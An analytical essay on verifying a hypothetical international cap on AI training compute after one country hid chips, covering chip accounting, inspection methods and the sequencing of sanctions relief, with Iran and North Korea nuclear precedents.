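1,300,000 acquired − 1,100,000 declared − 50,000 scrapped = 150,000 unaccounted for

Each of these figures may be wrong. The percentages below are assumptions.

| Figure | H100-equivalents | Possible error | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 1,300,000 | 3% | 39,000 |
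| Declared and counted | 1,100,000 | 0.5% | 5,500 |
| Scrapped | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 39,700 chips. Almost all of it comes from the first figure. A perfect census of the declared sites would reduce the combined error by only about 400 chips.

So B could hand over exactly 150,000 chips and keep another 39,000, and the records would still appear to match. B could use the hidden chips to complete a forbidden run in about 74 days. A would have a year's warning if B had only 7,900 hidden chips. To keep the number below that, inspectors must know how many chips B acquired to within 0.6%.

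The best way to reduce the error is to split the acquisitions by origin. Suppose B imported 1,000,000 of its chips and the sellers' records list every serial number. The whole error of 39,000 then lies in the 300,000 chips that B made itself, and equals 13% of them. Chip makers cut chips from discs of silicon called wafers, and many of the chips on each wafer are defective. If a wafer holds 60 chips and half of them work, 10,000 wafers yield 300,000 working chips. If B's engineers had quietly raised the working share to 60%, the same wafers would have yielded 360,000. Inspectors therefore need the factory's test results as well as its wafer count, and B will regard these as commercial secrets.

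Memory deliveries provide a separate check on the chip count. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use. If each of B's chips takes five stacks of memory, 300,000 chips need 1.5 million stacks. Deliveries of 1.8 million would suggest that B made 360,000 chips. The check fails if B hoards memory or learns to make its own.

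Public information is not nearly accurate enough to re-establish the count. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Of the chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. Inspectors with access to invoices and factories should do much better, though nobody has tried such an inspection in a country that had already hidden chips.

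B should also have to prove that it scrapped the chips it reports as scrapped. Exaggerating that number is the easiest way for B to make its count add up, since it requires only paperwork. If 10,000 of the 50,000 were still working, A would no longer have a year's warning. Inspectors should ask for disposal records and physical remains, and should count any chip with neither as missing.

### Searching for what the balance cannot exclude

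A satellite would probably have found B's original hidden site, which drew more than 100 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents), mainly from their cooling equipment. But if B split its remaining 39,000 chips among four buildings, each would hold 9,750 and fall just below that detection threshold.

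The paper argues that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After B's breach, they have to repeat the search. They can combine satellite images with grid records, building permits, tips from intelligence agencies and interviews with engineers. They can also use records from telecommunications companies. Separate buildings that train one model exchange large amounts of data, so unusually heavy traffic between two warehouses would justify a visit. These methods improve the odds of finding B's chips, but none can prove that inspectors have found them all. The paper predicts that the search will become impossible as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

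### Working out what the chips did

Electricity records are the most useful evidence about the past, because a power company may hold them outside the data centre. B's forbidden run would have used about 243 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. Suppose the meter at the hidden site shows 400 gigawatt-hours over the same period, and a fifth of that went to cooling. The chips then used 320, leaving 77 unexplained, which is enough for a second run over the cap, at 1.6e26 FLOP. B might have used the extra electricity for something innocent, such as running the finished model for customers, but it would have to show the records.

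The same question arises at the declared sites if monitoring lapsed there during the dispute. In six months without inspectors, 1,100,000 chips could perform about 6.8e27 FLOP, enough for 68 training runs at the cap. Inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of that work to rule out even one forbidden run from the totals alone. Much of the unexplained work would have run on clusters too small to train a large model, so inspectors can concentrate on the largest clusters.

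B could also hide work by understating how efficiently its chips run. If it claimed 3.5e14 useful FLOP per second for each declared chip when the real figure was 4e14, it would free up enough compute for a forbidden run every 21 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this among its open problems. Researchers cannot reliably predict how fully a given training job should use a given cluster, or how much power it should draw.

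Inspectors can check a training run that B admits to by repeating part of it. They pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random from those B saved during training, then rerun the training between them on a computer both sides trust, using the data and code B says it used. If B is telling the truth, the result should closely match the second checkpoint. Repeating a thousandth of B's forbidden run would take 1,000 chips about two weeks.

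The method is not ready, because nobody has built the jointly secured clusters it needs and a cheat might design data or code to pass a partial rerun. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run took place. B could have trained a second model on the same chips in another month, so inspectors would have to add up the compute used in all the verified runs and compare the total with what the chips and electricity could have delivered.

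Several of the better-known verification technologies record only what happens after they are installed. One is the network tap, which lets analysts compare the data passing between chips with the work the owner declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that some taps could be added to existing clusters, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips. Power sensors, which could also be added later, have the same limitation. Security features inside the chips could in principle have logged B's work all along, and in greater detail, but only if they were switched on and B's suppliers had not tampered with them. The paper warns that insecure chips might have to be replaced.

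The remaining source of evidence is the people involved. A run that lasted 96 days on 150,000 chips must have needed many engineers, technicians and managers. Inspectors should interview them separately and compare their accounts with the logs. B must promise not to punish anyone who talks, and the inspectors should not tell either A or B who did.

### Sealing the surplus

Once inspectors have counted the 150,000 chips, the chips should stay switched off until the checks on past workloads are finished, even though B will want to use them sooner. In the meantime, inspectors can lock them in a few large stores with numbered seals, cameras and a meter on the power supply. After the checks, the chips should move to monitored data centres in batches.

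Monthly visits, the IAEA's standard for highly enriched uranium, would be far too rare. If B broke the seals the day after a visit, its chips could pass the cap before inspectors returned. The cameras must send their images to the verification body immediately, and B must agree that inspectors may enter if a camera fails for more than a few hours. The images should never be stored on memory cards that B holds, because in Iran the footage was useless to inspectors while the political dispute lasted.

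B may prefer sealing its chips to destroying them because it gets to keep them, but they will lose value as better ones appear. A fixed date for ending the checks would therefore protect B against a deliberately slow investigation. A should also consider that sealed chips, like Iran's stored centrifuges, make a second breach quicker.

### How much extra access, and for whom

B hid a data centre, so ordinary inspections of declared sites are no longer enough. It should temporarily accept short-notice visits to undeclared sites, inspectors living near its largest clusters, access to chip factories and interviews with staff. South Africa voluntarily accepted this kind of broad access, which was the main reason the agency could reach a conclusion in two years.

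The search for chips should end when the evidence is good enough, which A and B could define as knowing the balance to within 7,900 chips and having two counts, six months apart, produce the same result. They also need a time limit of perhaps three years, because some of B's factory records may be lost and the balance may never become that precise. If the search reaches that limit first, the verification body should publish the remaining uncertainty, and the parties can decide whether a lower cap or more sealed chips would make up for it. A should not be able to extend the search on its own.

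B will object that one-sided inspections are humiliating and that A also stopped observing its cap. The second objection is fair, so A has to show what its laboratories trained during the suspension, using the same logs, meter records and reruns that it demands of B. If A kept B's inspectors in its data centres throughout, as it should have, most of this record already exists and the check will be short.

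A did not hide chips, however, so B does not have the same reason to search A's warehouses. It would be sensible to apply the same census, sensors and routine inspections to both countries for as long as the agreement lasts, and to subject only B to the extra searches until the conditions above are met. A could make this easier to accept by agreeing that any party caught hiding chips in future, including A, will face the same searches. Some of A's officials will resist even the routine inspections, since inspectors in A's data centres could see the work of leading companies.

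### Targeting and espionage

B may fear that inspectors will help A choose targets, as Iran argues now. The Business Times notes that military action has followed the IAEA's findings twice in 18 months. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the agency probably wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says this could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information. Iraq is an older precedent. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

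The timing of the strikes does not show that inspection data guided them. Iran told the agency that the new Isfahan plant had also been attacked. Inspectors had never been there and did not know exactly where it was, so if Iran's statement is true, the attackers did not need inspectors to find it. Still, the findings may have helped justify attacks, and no confidentiality rule can prevent that.

The locations of large data centres are less sensitive than what an inspector could learn inside, because satellites can already see them. An inspector could learn which cooling plant or substation a whole site depends on, for example, or how badly an attack had damaged the site. Inspectors don't need this information to count chips, so B could let them read serial numbers and meters while screening off the cooling and power equipment, and could insist that no drawings leave the site.

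Other precautions would protect B's commercial and military secrets:

- Inspectors analyse logs and model files on a secured computer inside B's building, and take away only the result of an agreed test.
- B can reject individual inspectors, up to a fixed number each year, so that it cannot use rejections to block every team.
- The verification body holds the detailed register, and A receives only national totals.
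- At an especially sensitive site, B may switch the chips off under seal and prove it with an outside power meter, instead of letting inspectors examine the work.

B could also reveal its sites gradually. It would first give the verification body a digital fingerprint of each entry in its register, which is a short code computed from the entry and a random number. Nobody can work out the address from the code, and B cannot change the entry without changing the code. Inspectors would then choose codes at random, and B would disclose only the matching entries before each visit. Inspectors would still see every site by the end of the census, but B would have time to stop disclosing sites if information from the first visits leaked.

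These measures protect information better than they protect buildings. A could also promise in writing not to attack any site under inspection, and B could suspend visits if A broke that promise. Iran would point out that its sites were bombed even though a resolution of the IAEA's members had already described attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of international law. B therefore has reason to ask for more than a promise, such as having A's own inspectors and technicians live at the largest sites. A would hesitate to bomb sites where its own people lived. It could withdraw them first, but their departure would give B some warning.

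## Putting relief and restored limits in order

The two sides may agree on what each has to undo but still disagree about who goes first, because whoever goes first gives something up before knowing whether the other side will follow.

### Five possible orders

| Order | Who bears the risk | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| B complies first, then A grants relief | B, which could surrender its chips and get nothing | A, because B cheated first |
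| A grants relief first, then B complies | A, which could reopen trade while B keeps its chips | B, because A can close the trade again but B cannot hide the same chips twice |
| Both act at once | Both, for as long as one side's steps take longer than the other's | Governments that cannot afford to be seen giving in |
| Alternating tranches | Each in turn, for one portion at a time | Both, if neither will accept the whole risk |
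| Deposit with a third party | Both, if the third party is biased or cannot deliver | Whichever side would otherwise have to move first |

A has the better claim in principle, since the rules on countermeasures let it wait until B has ended the breach and repaired the damage. B can reply that A is now over the cap too, and that nothing obliges A's next government to keep the current government's promises.

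The 1994 agreement with North Korea came close to putting relief first, since it postponed the full accounting of the country's past nuclear work. The United States provided over $400 million in energy aid between 1995 and 2002 (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*) but never received the accounting.

Simultaneous action is hard to arrange, though it sounds fair, because A can restore cloud access in hours while B needs weeks to have its chips counted. A deposit avoids the question of who goes first, but only for things that a third party can hold. A could send a shipment of chips to a warehouse in a neutral country, and the warehouse would release them when inspectors reported that B had finished. Depositing B's forbidden model would not help, because B could keep a copy.

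### What tranches can and cannot do

A tranche is a portion of relief that A releases at an agreed point in the sequence. A simple calculation shows why dividing relief into tranches helps.

Suppose B's steps cost it 60 in all, counting idle chips and lost secrecy, and A's relief is worth 100 to B. If A delivers all the relief at the start and cannot take it back, B already has its 100 when its turn comes. B will then complete its steps only if it expects to gain at least 60 from the agreement's survival, for example through future trade and A's continued restraint. That is the lasting benefit, and B discounts it because it comes later. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9 per round, a benefit of *b* in every future round is worth 9*b* now:

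*b* × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9*b*

So the agreement would have to bring B about 6.7 per round.

Now suppose A grants relief in ten tranches, each worth 10 to B, and B follows each one with a step that leaves it 6 worse off. B gains 4 from each completed round. It can take a tranche and stop at any time, but it then loses the remaining tranches. The table ignores discounting between rounds.

| B's step | Cost of the step | Net gain from later rounds | Lasting benefit needed |
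|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 36 | None |
| 5th | 6 | 20 | None |
| 8th | 6 | 8 | None |
| 9th | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10th | 6 | 0 | 6 |

By the tenth step B has all its relief, so the lasting benefit is its only reason to finish. But that benefit has to be worth just 6, or about 0.7 per round, a tenth of what a single payment required. A also risks less, since B can leave with one unearned tranche of 10 instead of the whole 100.

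Tranches do not help if the agreement has no lasting benefit. B would take the tenth and final tranche, then skip the tenth step. Foreseeing this, A would withhold that tranche. B would then gain nothing from taking its ninth step and would skip it too, so A would withhold the ninth tranche, and so on back to the first. If both sides reasoned this way, A would never grant any relief. Less far-sighted governments might start the sequence and see it fail near the end.

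Doubt that the agreement will last has a similar effect. If B sees a 20% chance in each round that A will leave for good, a benefit of *b* per round is worth only about 2.6*b*. B would then need a benefit of 2.3 per round to take the last step, or 23 per round if A had provided everything in advance.

The parties can make the end of the sequence easier in several ways:

- **A cheaper last step.** If the tenth step costs B only 2 and the other nine share the remaining 58, a lasting benefit of 2 is enough.
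- **B acts first in each round.** A then has the last move and might keep the final tranche, so this works best if A has more to lose from a collapse.
- **A deposit.** A third party holds the last tranche, so A cannot keep it and B cannot collect it early.

Dividing the relief into smaller tranches also helps, but inspectors must check each one. With 100 tranches, B would lose only 0.6 on the last step. But if inspectors needed two weeks to confirm each step, the sequence would take almost four years, compared with 20 weeks for ten tranches.

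### The 2013 interim deal with Iran

On 24 November 2013 Iran and six powers agreed on the Joint Plan of Action, a six-month deal that froze the most sensitive parts of Iran's nuclear programme while they negotiated a permanent agreement. It took effect on 20 January 2014. That morning the IAEA reported that Iran had stopped enriching uranium above 5% and begun to dilute part of its 20% stockpile. The United States and its partners began sanctions relief the same day, according to American officials in Iran Watch's *Briefing on Iran and Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014).

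The largest item was $4.2 billion of Iran's own money, held in restricted accounts abroad. The dates and sums come from the US government's summary, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *White House* (2014).

| Date in 2014 | Payment | Specific condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | – |
| 1 March | $450 million | Iran has done half of the required dilution |
| 7 March | $550 million | – |
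| 10 April | $550 million | – |
| 15 April | $450 million | Iran has done all of the required dilution |
| 14 May | $550 million | – |
| 17 June | $550 million | – |
| 20 July | $550 million | Iran has met all its commitments |

Every payment also depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping to the deal. $900 million paid for a physical change to the stockpile, and most of the rest paid Iran for continuing the freeze. If Iran had collected a payment and walked away, it would have gained at most 13% of the total. The final payment came on the last day, so the other side could withhold it until Iran had done everything it agreed to.

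Iran completed its steps and received all eight payments, according to the Arms Control Association. The payments probably helped, but Iran's main reason to finish was the prospect of a permanent agreement. About $100 billion of its foreign reserves remained restricted, and American officials expected oil sanctions to cost it another $30 billion during the six months. Only a permanent agreement would end those losses so, in the terms of the calculation, Iran expected a large lasting benefit.

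The parties missed their deadline for a permanent agreement and extended the interim deal. Iran received $2.8 billion for the four months to November 2014, then $700 million a month until June 2015. The monthly price of the freeze was the same as under the original $4.2 billion. In return, Iran took some smaller additional steps, such as turning another 60 kg of its 20% uranium into reactor fuel and letting inspectors visit its centrifuge workshops twice as often.

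Sources disagree about when the interim deal ended. The Arms Control Association gives 18 October 2015. The IAEA (2016) records that the parties asked it to continue monitoring after June 2015 and declared the deal over only in January 2016, when the permanent limits took effect. By this account, there was no gap between the two sets of limits. A and B should likewise keep B's freeze in place until the restored limits take effect, even if the talks run late.

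Iran reportedly had difficulty moving parts of the first five instalments to its own banks, according to the Arms Control Association. Washington could therefore say it had released the money while Iran denied receiving it. For A and B, a tranche should count as delivered when B can use it.

### The exchange of January 2016

The permanent agreement used a different order. *Annex V*, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, sets out three main dates:

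1. **Finalisation Day**, 14 July 2015. The parties concluded the agreement, and the UN Security Council endorsed it six days later.
2. **Adoption Day**, 18 October 2015. The agreement took effect and preparations began. The European Union was to pass a regulation ending its sanctions, and the United States was to issue waivers, both to apply only from the third date.
3. **Implementation Day**, with no fixed date. It would come when the IAEA had verified Iran's steps, and relief would begin "simultaneously".

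Iran therefore did the physical work first. On 28 December it shipped more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It cut the centrifuges at its Natanz plant from over 16,000 to 5,060, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. It also removed the core vessel of its Arak reactor and filled the openings with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed each item in a short report, and the sanctions relief took effect that day.

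For about three months Iran bore most of the risk. If the United States had refused to act in January, Iran could not have got its uranium back quickly or reused the reactor vessel. The plan reduced that risk in two ways. The American waivers already existed and needed only the IAEA's report to take effect, so the United States did not have to make a new decision about whether Iran had done enough. The IAEA also had to report only whether Iran had completed a list of steps that everyone had agreed on six months earlier.

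The other side took little risk before the report and had already gained a good deal by then. Moniz (2016), in *Statement from Secretary Moniz on Implementation Day*, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the agreement and at least a year afterwards. Moniz was the US energy secretary and had helped negotiate the deal, so he had an interest in presenting it well, but the reductions in uranium and centrifuges support his claim that breakout time increased.

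*Annex V* also left some relief for much later. The United States would at first only waive the sanctions laws, and would ask Congress to repeal them on "Transition Day", up to eight years after Adoption Day. It left the agreement in 2018, before Transition Day. By then Iran had filled its reactor vessel with concrete in return for waivers that a president could stop renewing.

A and B could copy the prepared orders and the short technical report. But B has less reason than Iran to accept three months of one-sided work, because A is also over the limits and has its own steps to complete.

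### North Korea, 2005–2008

In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia, North Korea agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons. The same month the US Treasury blacklisted Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, and the authorities there froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

The six countries tried again on 13 February 2007. North Korea would shut down its plutonium complex at Yongbyon within 60 days and receive a first shipment of 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement*. North Korea missed the April deadline because it was still waiting for its money from Macau. The Arms Control Association reported that a senior American official, asked whether the shutdown had to be complete before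 the oil arrived, replied, "I don’t think we’ve attached a great deal of specificity to that." The other countries set no new deadline and named no penalty. North Korea shut the complex in July, after receiving the money.

In the next round, agreed on 3 October 2007, North Korea would disable three plants at Yongbyon by the end of the year, putting them out of action for at least a year, and declare all its nuclear programmes by the same deadline. In return, the five other countries would bring its total aid to a million tons of fuel oil or the equivalent, with each providing an equal share. The United States would also act "in parallel" to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, a listing that kept the country from borrowing from the World Bank.

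The parties called this "action for action", but the phrase does not specify whose action comes first or how much each is worth. In June 2008 North Korea complained that it had completed 80% of the disablement but had received only 36% of the aid. The complaint had some basis, but the agreement had set no deadline for the fuel. North Korea could also import only a limited amount of oil each month, as the Arms Control Association explained, so China and South Korea were to send other kinds of energy aid.

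North Korea responded by removing spent fuel rods from its reactor more slowly. At the start of 2008 it was removing 80 a day. It cut this to 30 a day in February and 15 in November, according to Kim (2010) in *The Torturous Dilemma*. About 3,000 of the 8,000 rods were still in the reactor by then. Removing them would take 38 days at the original rate, but 200 days at 15 a day.

The more serious dispute was about verification.

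| Date in 2008 | North Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Declares 38 kg of plutonium; blows up a cooling tower at Yongbyon | Lifts some trade restrictions; gives Congress 45 days' notice of delisting |
| 11 August | – | Declines to delist without a verification plan |
| 26 August | Announces that it has stopped the disablement | – |
| 22–24 September | Removes IAEA seals and cameras; bars inspectors from the reprocessing plant | – |
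| 11–12 October | Resumes the disablement | Delists North Korea after a mostly oral agreement on verification |
| 12 November | Denies that it agreed to let inspectors take samples | – |
| 8–11 December | Refuses a written verification plan | Fails to get one before President Bush leaves office |

North Korea had the stronger case in August. The U.S. State Department had itself described delisting as dependent on the declaration and the disablement, and North Korea argued that verification belonged to a later phase. The Americans had a practical reason to add verification as a condition, because the declaration gave no details about uranium enrichment or nuclear help to Syria, and nobody could check the plutonium figure without samples. But they should have made the condition explicit in October 2007, when they still had all their relief to offer.

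By November 2008 North Korea had the delisting it most wanted. It could expect little more from the sequence, because Japan was refusing to supply its 200,000 tons of fuel until North Korea accounted for the Japanese citizens it had abducted. Admitting inspectors with sampling kits would have been a significant concession. This fits the calculation, in which the last step fails once the relief has arrived. Analysts at the time suggested another explanation, that North Korea preferred to bargain over verification with the incoming Obama administration. Both explanations could be true, since a government that expects a better offer next year has less reason to finish the current steps.

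The countries supplying aid then disagreed. American officials announced that fuel deliveries would stop, but Russia and China kept linking theirs to the disablement, while South Korea reconsidered a shipment of steel. By March 2009 North Korea had received 690,000 of the million tons promised. It launched a long-range rocket in April. After the Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its plants, and in May it tested another nuclear device.

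The 2016 exchange avoided the dispute over verification because Iran and the IAEA had to finish their inspection arrangements before any relief began. A and B should likewise sign the rules for counting chips, sampling workloads and visiting undeclared sites before either takes its first step.

### What makes a good checkpoint

A checkpoint is a step that triggers the other side's next move. It should be observable, quick to confirm, hard to reverse, and about as valuable as the relief that depends on it, though few steps meet all four conditions.

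A step is a better trigger for relief if inspectors can observe it. Inspectors could see the concrete in the Arak reactor vessel, but they had no such way to confirm North Korea's figure of 38 kg for its plutonium. The United States could reasonably reward North Korea for handing over more than 18,000 pages of operating records in May 2008, but the truth of the declaration was a poor trigger for relief until inspectors had the means to test it.

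Each step should be quick to confirm, because a slow check leaves one side exposed and gives political opponents time to object. Iran was due to receive its second payment on 1 March 2014, and the head of the IAEA confirmed the uranium dilution on 3 March.

Each side wants the other's steps to be permanent and its own to be reversible in case the other defaults. Iran's excess centrifuges went into a monitored hall at Natanz, where Iran could have retrieved them, although inspectors would have noticed. The parties can start with steps that either can undo within days and leave permanent ones until both have received something. It also matters which kinds of relief A can withdraw, because B should not have to destroy chips in return for a licence that A can cancel the next day.

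**Steps should be matched in value.** North Korea's demolition of a cooling tower was easy to see and impossible to reverse quickly, but the tower had been idle for almost a year and its demolition was not on the list of agreed steps. North Korea billed the United States $2.5 million for it. The two sides can also value the same relief differently. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called North Korea's removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism a formality because many other sanctions remained, whereas North Korea had stopped disabling its nuclear facilities when the removal was delayed.

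For hidden chips, A can measure value by breakout time.

| Chips B still hides | Share surrendered | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0% | 19 days |
| 75,000 | 50% | 39 days |
| 15,000 | 90% | 193 days |
| 7,900 | 95% | 1 year |

When B surrenders the first half of its chips, A gains less than three weeks of warning, but going from 90% to 95% gains A almost six months. If A gave the same relief for each chip, B could collect half the relief while remaining almost as dangerous. Giving more relief for the last chips would reflect their value to A, but B also has the most reason to keep those chips, so its hardest step would come at the end. It would be better not to divide the surrender, since inspectors can seal every chip at the known site in one operation. A should then give the relief for it in one tranche.

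### When a step is late or incomplete

Some delays are harmless. Iran expected to open a plant in December 2013 that would convert its low-enriched uranium gas into powder, but did not complete it until May 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action* (2014). The stockpile meanwhile grew from about 7,600 kg to 8,475 kg. The other side continued its payments because the deal capped the stockpile only at the end of the six months. By November 2014 the stockpile had fallen to 7,400 kg. Because the deadline applied to the result, Iran had room to fix a construction delay without being in breach.

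A and B should also state in advance exactly which step a side may withhold when its relief is late. Mallard and Sabet (2021), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, describe the procedure that the 2015 agreement gave Iran if sanctions relief failed to arrive. Iran would first consult the country responsible, with no time limit. A working group then had 30 working days, after which any member could take the matter to the Joint Commission. If that failed, Iran could reduce its compliance, but the text did not make clear whether Iran needed anyone's permission.

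The following rules would cover most cases. The periods are suggestions.

- **Short delays move the timetable.** If B is up to 14 days late, A's matching relief comes the same number of days later. The same applies in reverse.
- **Stop before reversing.** After a longer delay, the other side may withhold its next step but may not undo earlier ones for 60 days. North Korea began removing seals 27 days after it announced that it had stopped the disablement, which left little time for talks.
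- **Part payment only for useful parts.** If A restores cloud access for 70% of B's customers, those customers can use it, so B can give A credit for 70%. If inspectors have counted 90% of B's 1,100,000 declared chips, the other 110,000 could still pass the cap in 26 days, so B has not earned 90% of the relief for the count.
- **No new conditions.** A side that discovers it needs something more must ask for it in the next phase or offer something extra in return.
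- **No grace period for dangerous acts.** If B breaks the seals on its hidden chips, A cannot wait 14 days, because those chips need only 19 to pass the cap.

The verification body should report whether a delay has a technical cause, since each government will suspect the other of stalling, but it may not always be able to tell. Kim attributes North Korea's missed deadline in 2007 partly to technical problems and partly to a deliberate effort to match the pace of the fuel deliveries. The grace period should therefore be the same whatever the cause, which also lets A and B continue without agreeing on the cause.

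### Which compute steps can trigger relief

The times in this table are estimates. They assume that inspectors already have access and that the two sides have agreed on methods.

| Step | Who acts | Time to confirm | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off and seal the hidden site | B | Days | Opening |
| Restore cloud access | A | A day or two; B's customers can test it | Opening |
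| Stop training above the cap | A | Days, if B's inspectors are still in A's data centres | Opening |
| Deliver new chips | A | Weeks | Middle |
| Count the declared chips | B | Two weeks of counting, plus preparation | Middle |
| Finish the census by matching it to sales and factory records and repeating the count | B | Six months or more | End |
| Delete the forbidden model | B | Nobody can fully confirm it | Required, but not a trigger |

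The three opening steps suit a simultaneous exchange like that of January 2016. A would prepare the orders that restore cloud access and the cap, and B would admit the inspectors with their seals. When the verification body reported that both sides were ready, all three steps would take effect on the same day. Either side could quickly reverse its opening steps if the other defaulted, so neither would have to trust the other much. A faces one extra danger because B could use the restored cloud access for training, so cloud providers would have to report B's large jobs from the first day.

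The census takes too long to be handled the same way. If B had to wait six months for any further relief, it would have little reason to help the inspectors, and a change of government in A could end the process before B received anything. If A gave all the relief at the start of the census, B would have little reason to finish it. The payments to Iran in 2014 suggest a middle course, with regular relief while B's freeze holds and larger amounts at milestones such as the completed count. A would hold back a substantial part until the second count agreed with the first.

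That last part is well suited to a deposit, since B will have opened all its sites by then and A will be tempted to ask for more. Money would be easier to deposit than chips, which lose value in storage. B could also pay a third country in advance for its final chip order, and A's manufacturers could ship the chips when the verification body reported the result.

Early in the sequence, B should delete the forbidden model in front of inspectors, once they have tested it. A can reward the supervised deletion as an act of cooperation, but no important relief should depend on proof that every copy is gone, because A would then always have an excuse to withhold relief.

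## How the attempts to return to the Iran nuclear agreement went, 2021 to 2026

Since the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, negotiators have tried several times to bring it and Iran back under agreed terms. Talks in 2025 ended when Israel attacked Iran that June, but two other attempts produced detailed drafts. The Vienna talks of 2021–22 aimed to restore the 2015 agreement and came close to a finished text. The later attempt began in 2026, during a war, and aimed at a new agreement. It produced a signed memorandum in June, which began to fail within three weeks, and then a series of drafts that the two governments had not agreed on by early December.

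### Two opening demands

On 7 February 2021, less than three weeks after Joe Biden became president, each side said the other should go first. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the United States had to lift its sanctions in practice, not just on paper, and that Iran would return to its commitments after checking that this had been done. Biden told CBS that he would not lift sanctions to bring Iran to the table, and indicated that Iran first had to stop enriching uranium beyond the agreed limits.

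Iran argued that the United States should act first because it had left the agreement while inspectors were still reporting Iranian compliance. The United States argued that Iran's breaches were growing every month, whereas a president could lift sanctions quickly once Iran had acted. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had already suggested that the European Union "choreograph" the steps.

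Talks opened in Vienna on 6 April 2021. Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between hotels. One group of experts listed the sanctions that the United States would lift, and another listed the nuclear steps that Iran would take. Two weeks later the parties added a third group to work out the order of these steps. This let the experts make progress on both lists while the parties still argued over who would go first. By June the Iranian president's chief of staff claimed that Washington had agreed to lift about 1,040 sanctions, but American officials insisted that no part of the deal was final until all of it was agreed.

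Iran then elected a new president, Ebrahim Raisi, and the talks stopped for more than five months. His negotiators arrived in late November with new drafts. Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was withdrawing almost all the compromises of the spring. Meanwhile Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60%, so the nuclear list from the spring was out of date.

A pause would hurt A and B in the same way. If training efficiency rose tenfold a year, after five months a training run of 1e26 FLOP would produce a model that would have needed about 2.6e26 FLOP when the talks began. A and B should therefore freeze training above the cap while they negotiate.

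### The draft of February 2022

On 17 February 2022, Reuters, citing diplomats at the talks, described a draft of more than 20 pages that divided the return to the agreement into stages.

| Stage | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Stops enriching above 5%; frees Western prisoners | Allows the release of about $7 billion of Iranian money held in South Korea |
| Main phase, once both sides have confirmed the opening steps | Works back to the 2015 limits, including enrichment to no more than 3.67% | Lifts most of the sanctions |
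| "Re-Implementation Day" | Is back within the limits | Has oil waivers in force |

The diplomats' estimates of the time from approval to Re-Implementation Day ranged from one to three months.

The opening stage dealt sensibly with the dispute over who would go first. Each side could confirm the other's steps within days, because a prisoner's departure is easy to observe and monitors on the enrichment equipment show the enrichment level. Iran could resume enrichment above 5% if the money failed to arrive. The United States could not recover money that Iran had spent, but $7 billion was small compared with Iran's oil trade.

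Iran was to receive its main reward, relief from oil sanctions, only after it had shipped out its enriched uranium. The US president would waive the sanctions for 90 to 120 days at a time, as his predecessors had done until 2018, so a later president could end the relief by not renewing the waiver.

### The European text of August 2022

The talks stalled in March, and two days of indirect meetings in Qatar in June achieved nothing. On 8 August the European Union circulated what it called a final text.

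Accounts of the timetable for returning to the agreement differ. Al Jazeera's sources described four phases over two 60-day periods, while other press accounts said the whole sequence would take 165 days. Both are longer than the estimates in February. Al Jazeera also reported that Iran would export 50 million barrels of oil within 120 days to test whether the sanctions relief was real. That would be about 417,000 barrels a day, enough to show whether buyers could pay and banks would handle the money.

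Iran answered on 15 August, the United States on 24 August, and Iran again on 1 September. The US State Department called the last reply "not constructive". On 10 September the three European governments said Iran had chosen not to take the opportunity. Iran's crackdown on protests that autumn and its supply of drones to Russia made any deal much harder for Western governments to defend. In a video filmed in November, Biden said the agreement was dead but that his government would not announce it.

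Iran and the United States carried out one part of the plan separately in September 2023. Iran released five Americans, the United States released five Iranians, and $6 billion of Iran's money in South Korea moved to restricted accounts in Qatar. The exchange was small and both sides could see it happen, so it did not need a wider settlement.

### Why the Vienna talks failed

The order of the steps was not the main obstacle by the end. Four other disputes did more damage.

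**A guarantee against another exit.** Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave the agreement as Trump had, but Biden could not give one. A treaty would bind his successors more firmly, but it needs two-thirds of the Senate, and a president might still withdraw from it. In February 2022, 33 Republican senators warned Biden that the next administration would probably tear up any deal that bypassed the Senate, perhaps as early as January 2025. If the parties had approved the European text on the day it appeared and taken 165 days to carry it out, full sanctions relief would have started on 20 January 2023, exactly two years before the next inauguration. Few foreign companies would build a refinery or a factory in Iran if sanctions might return after two years.

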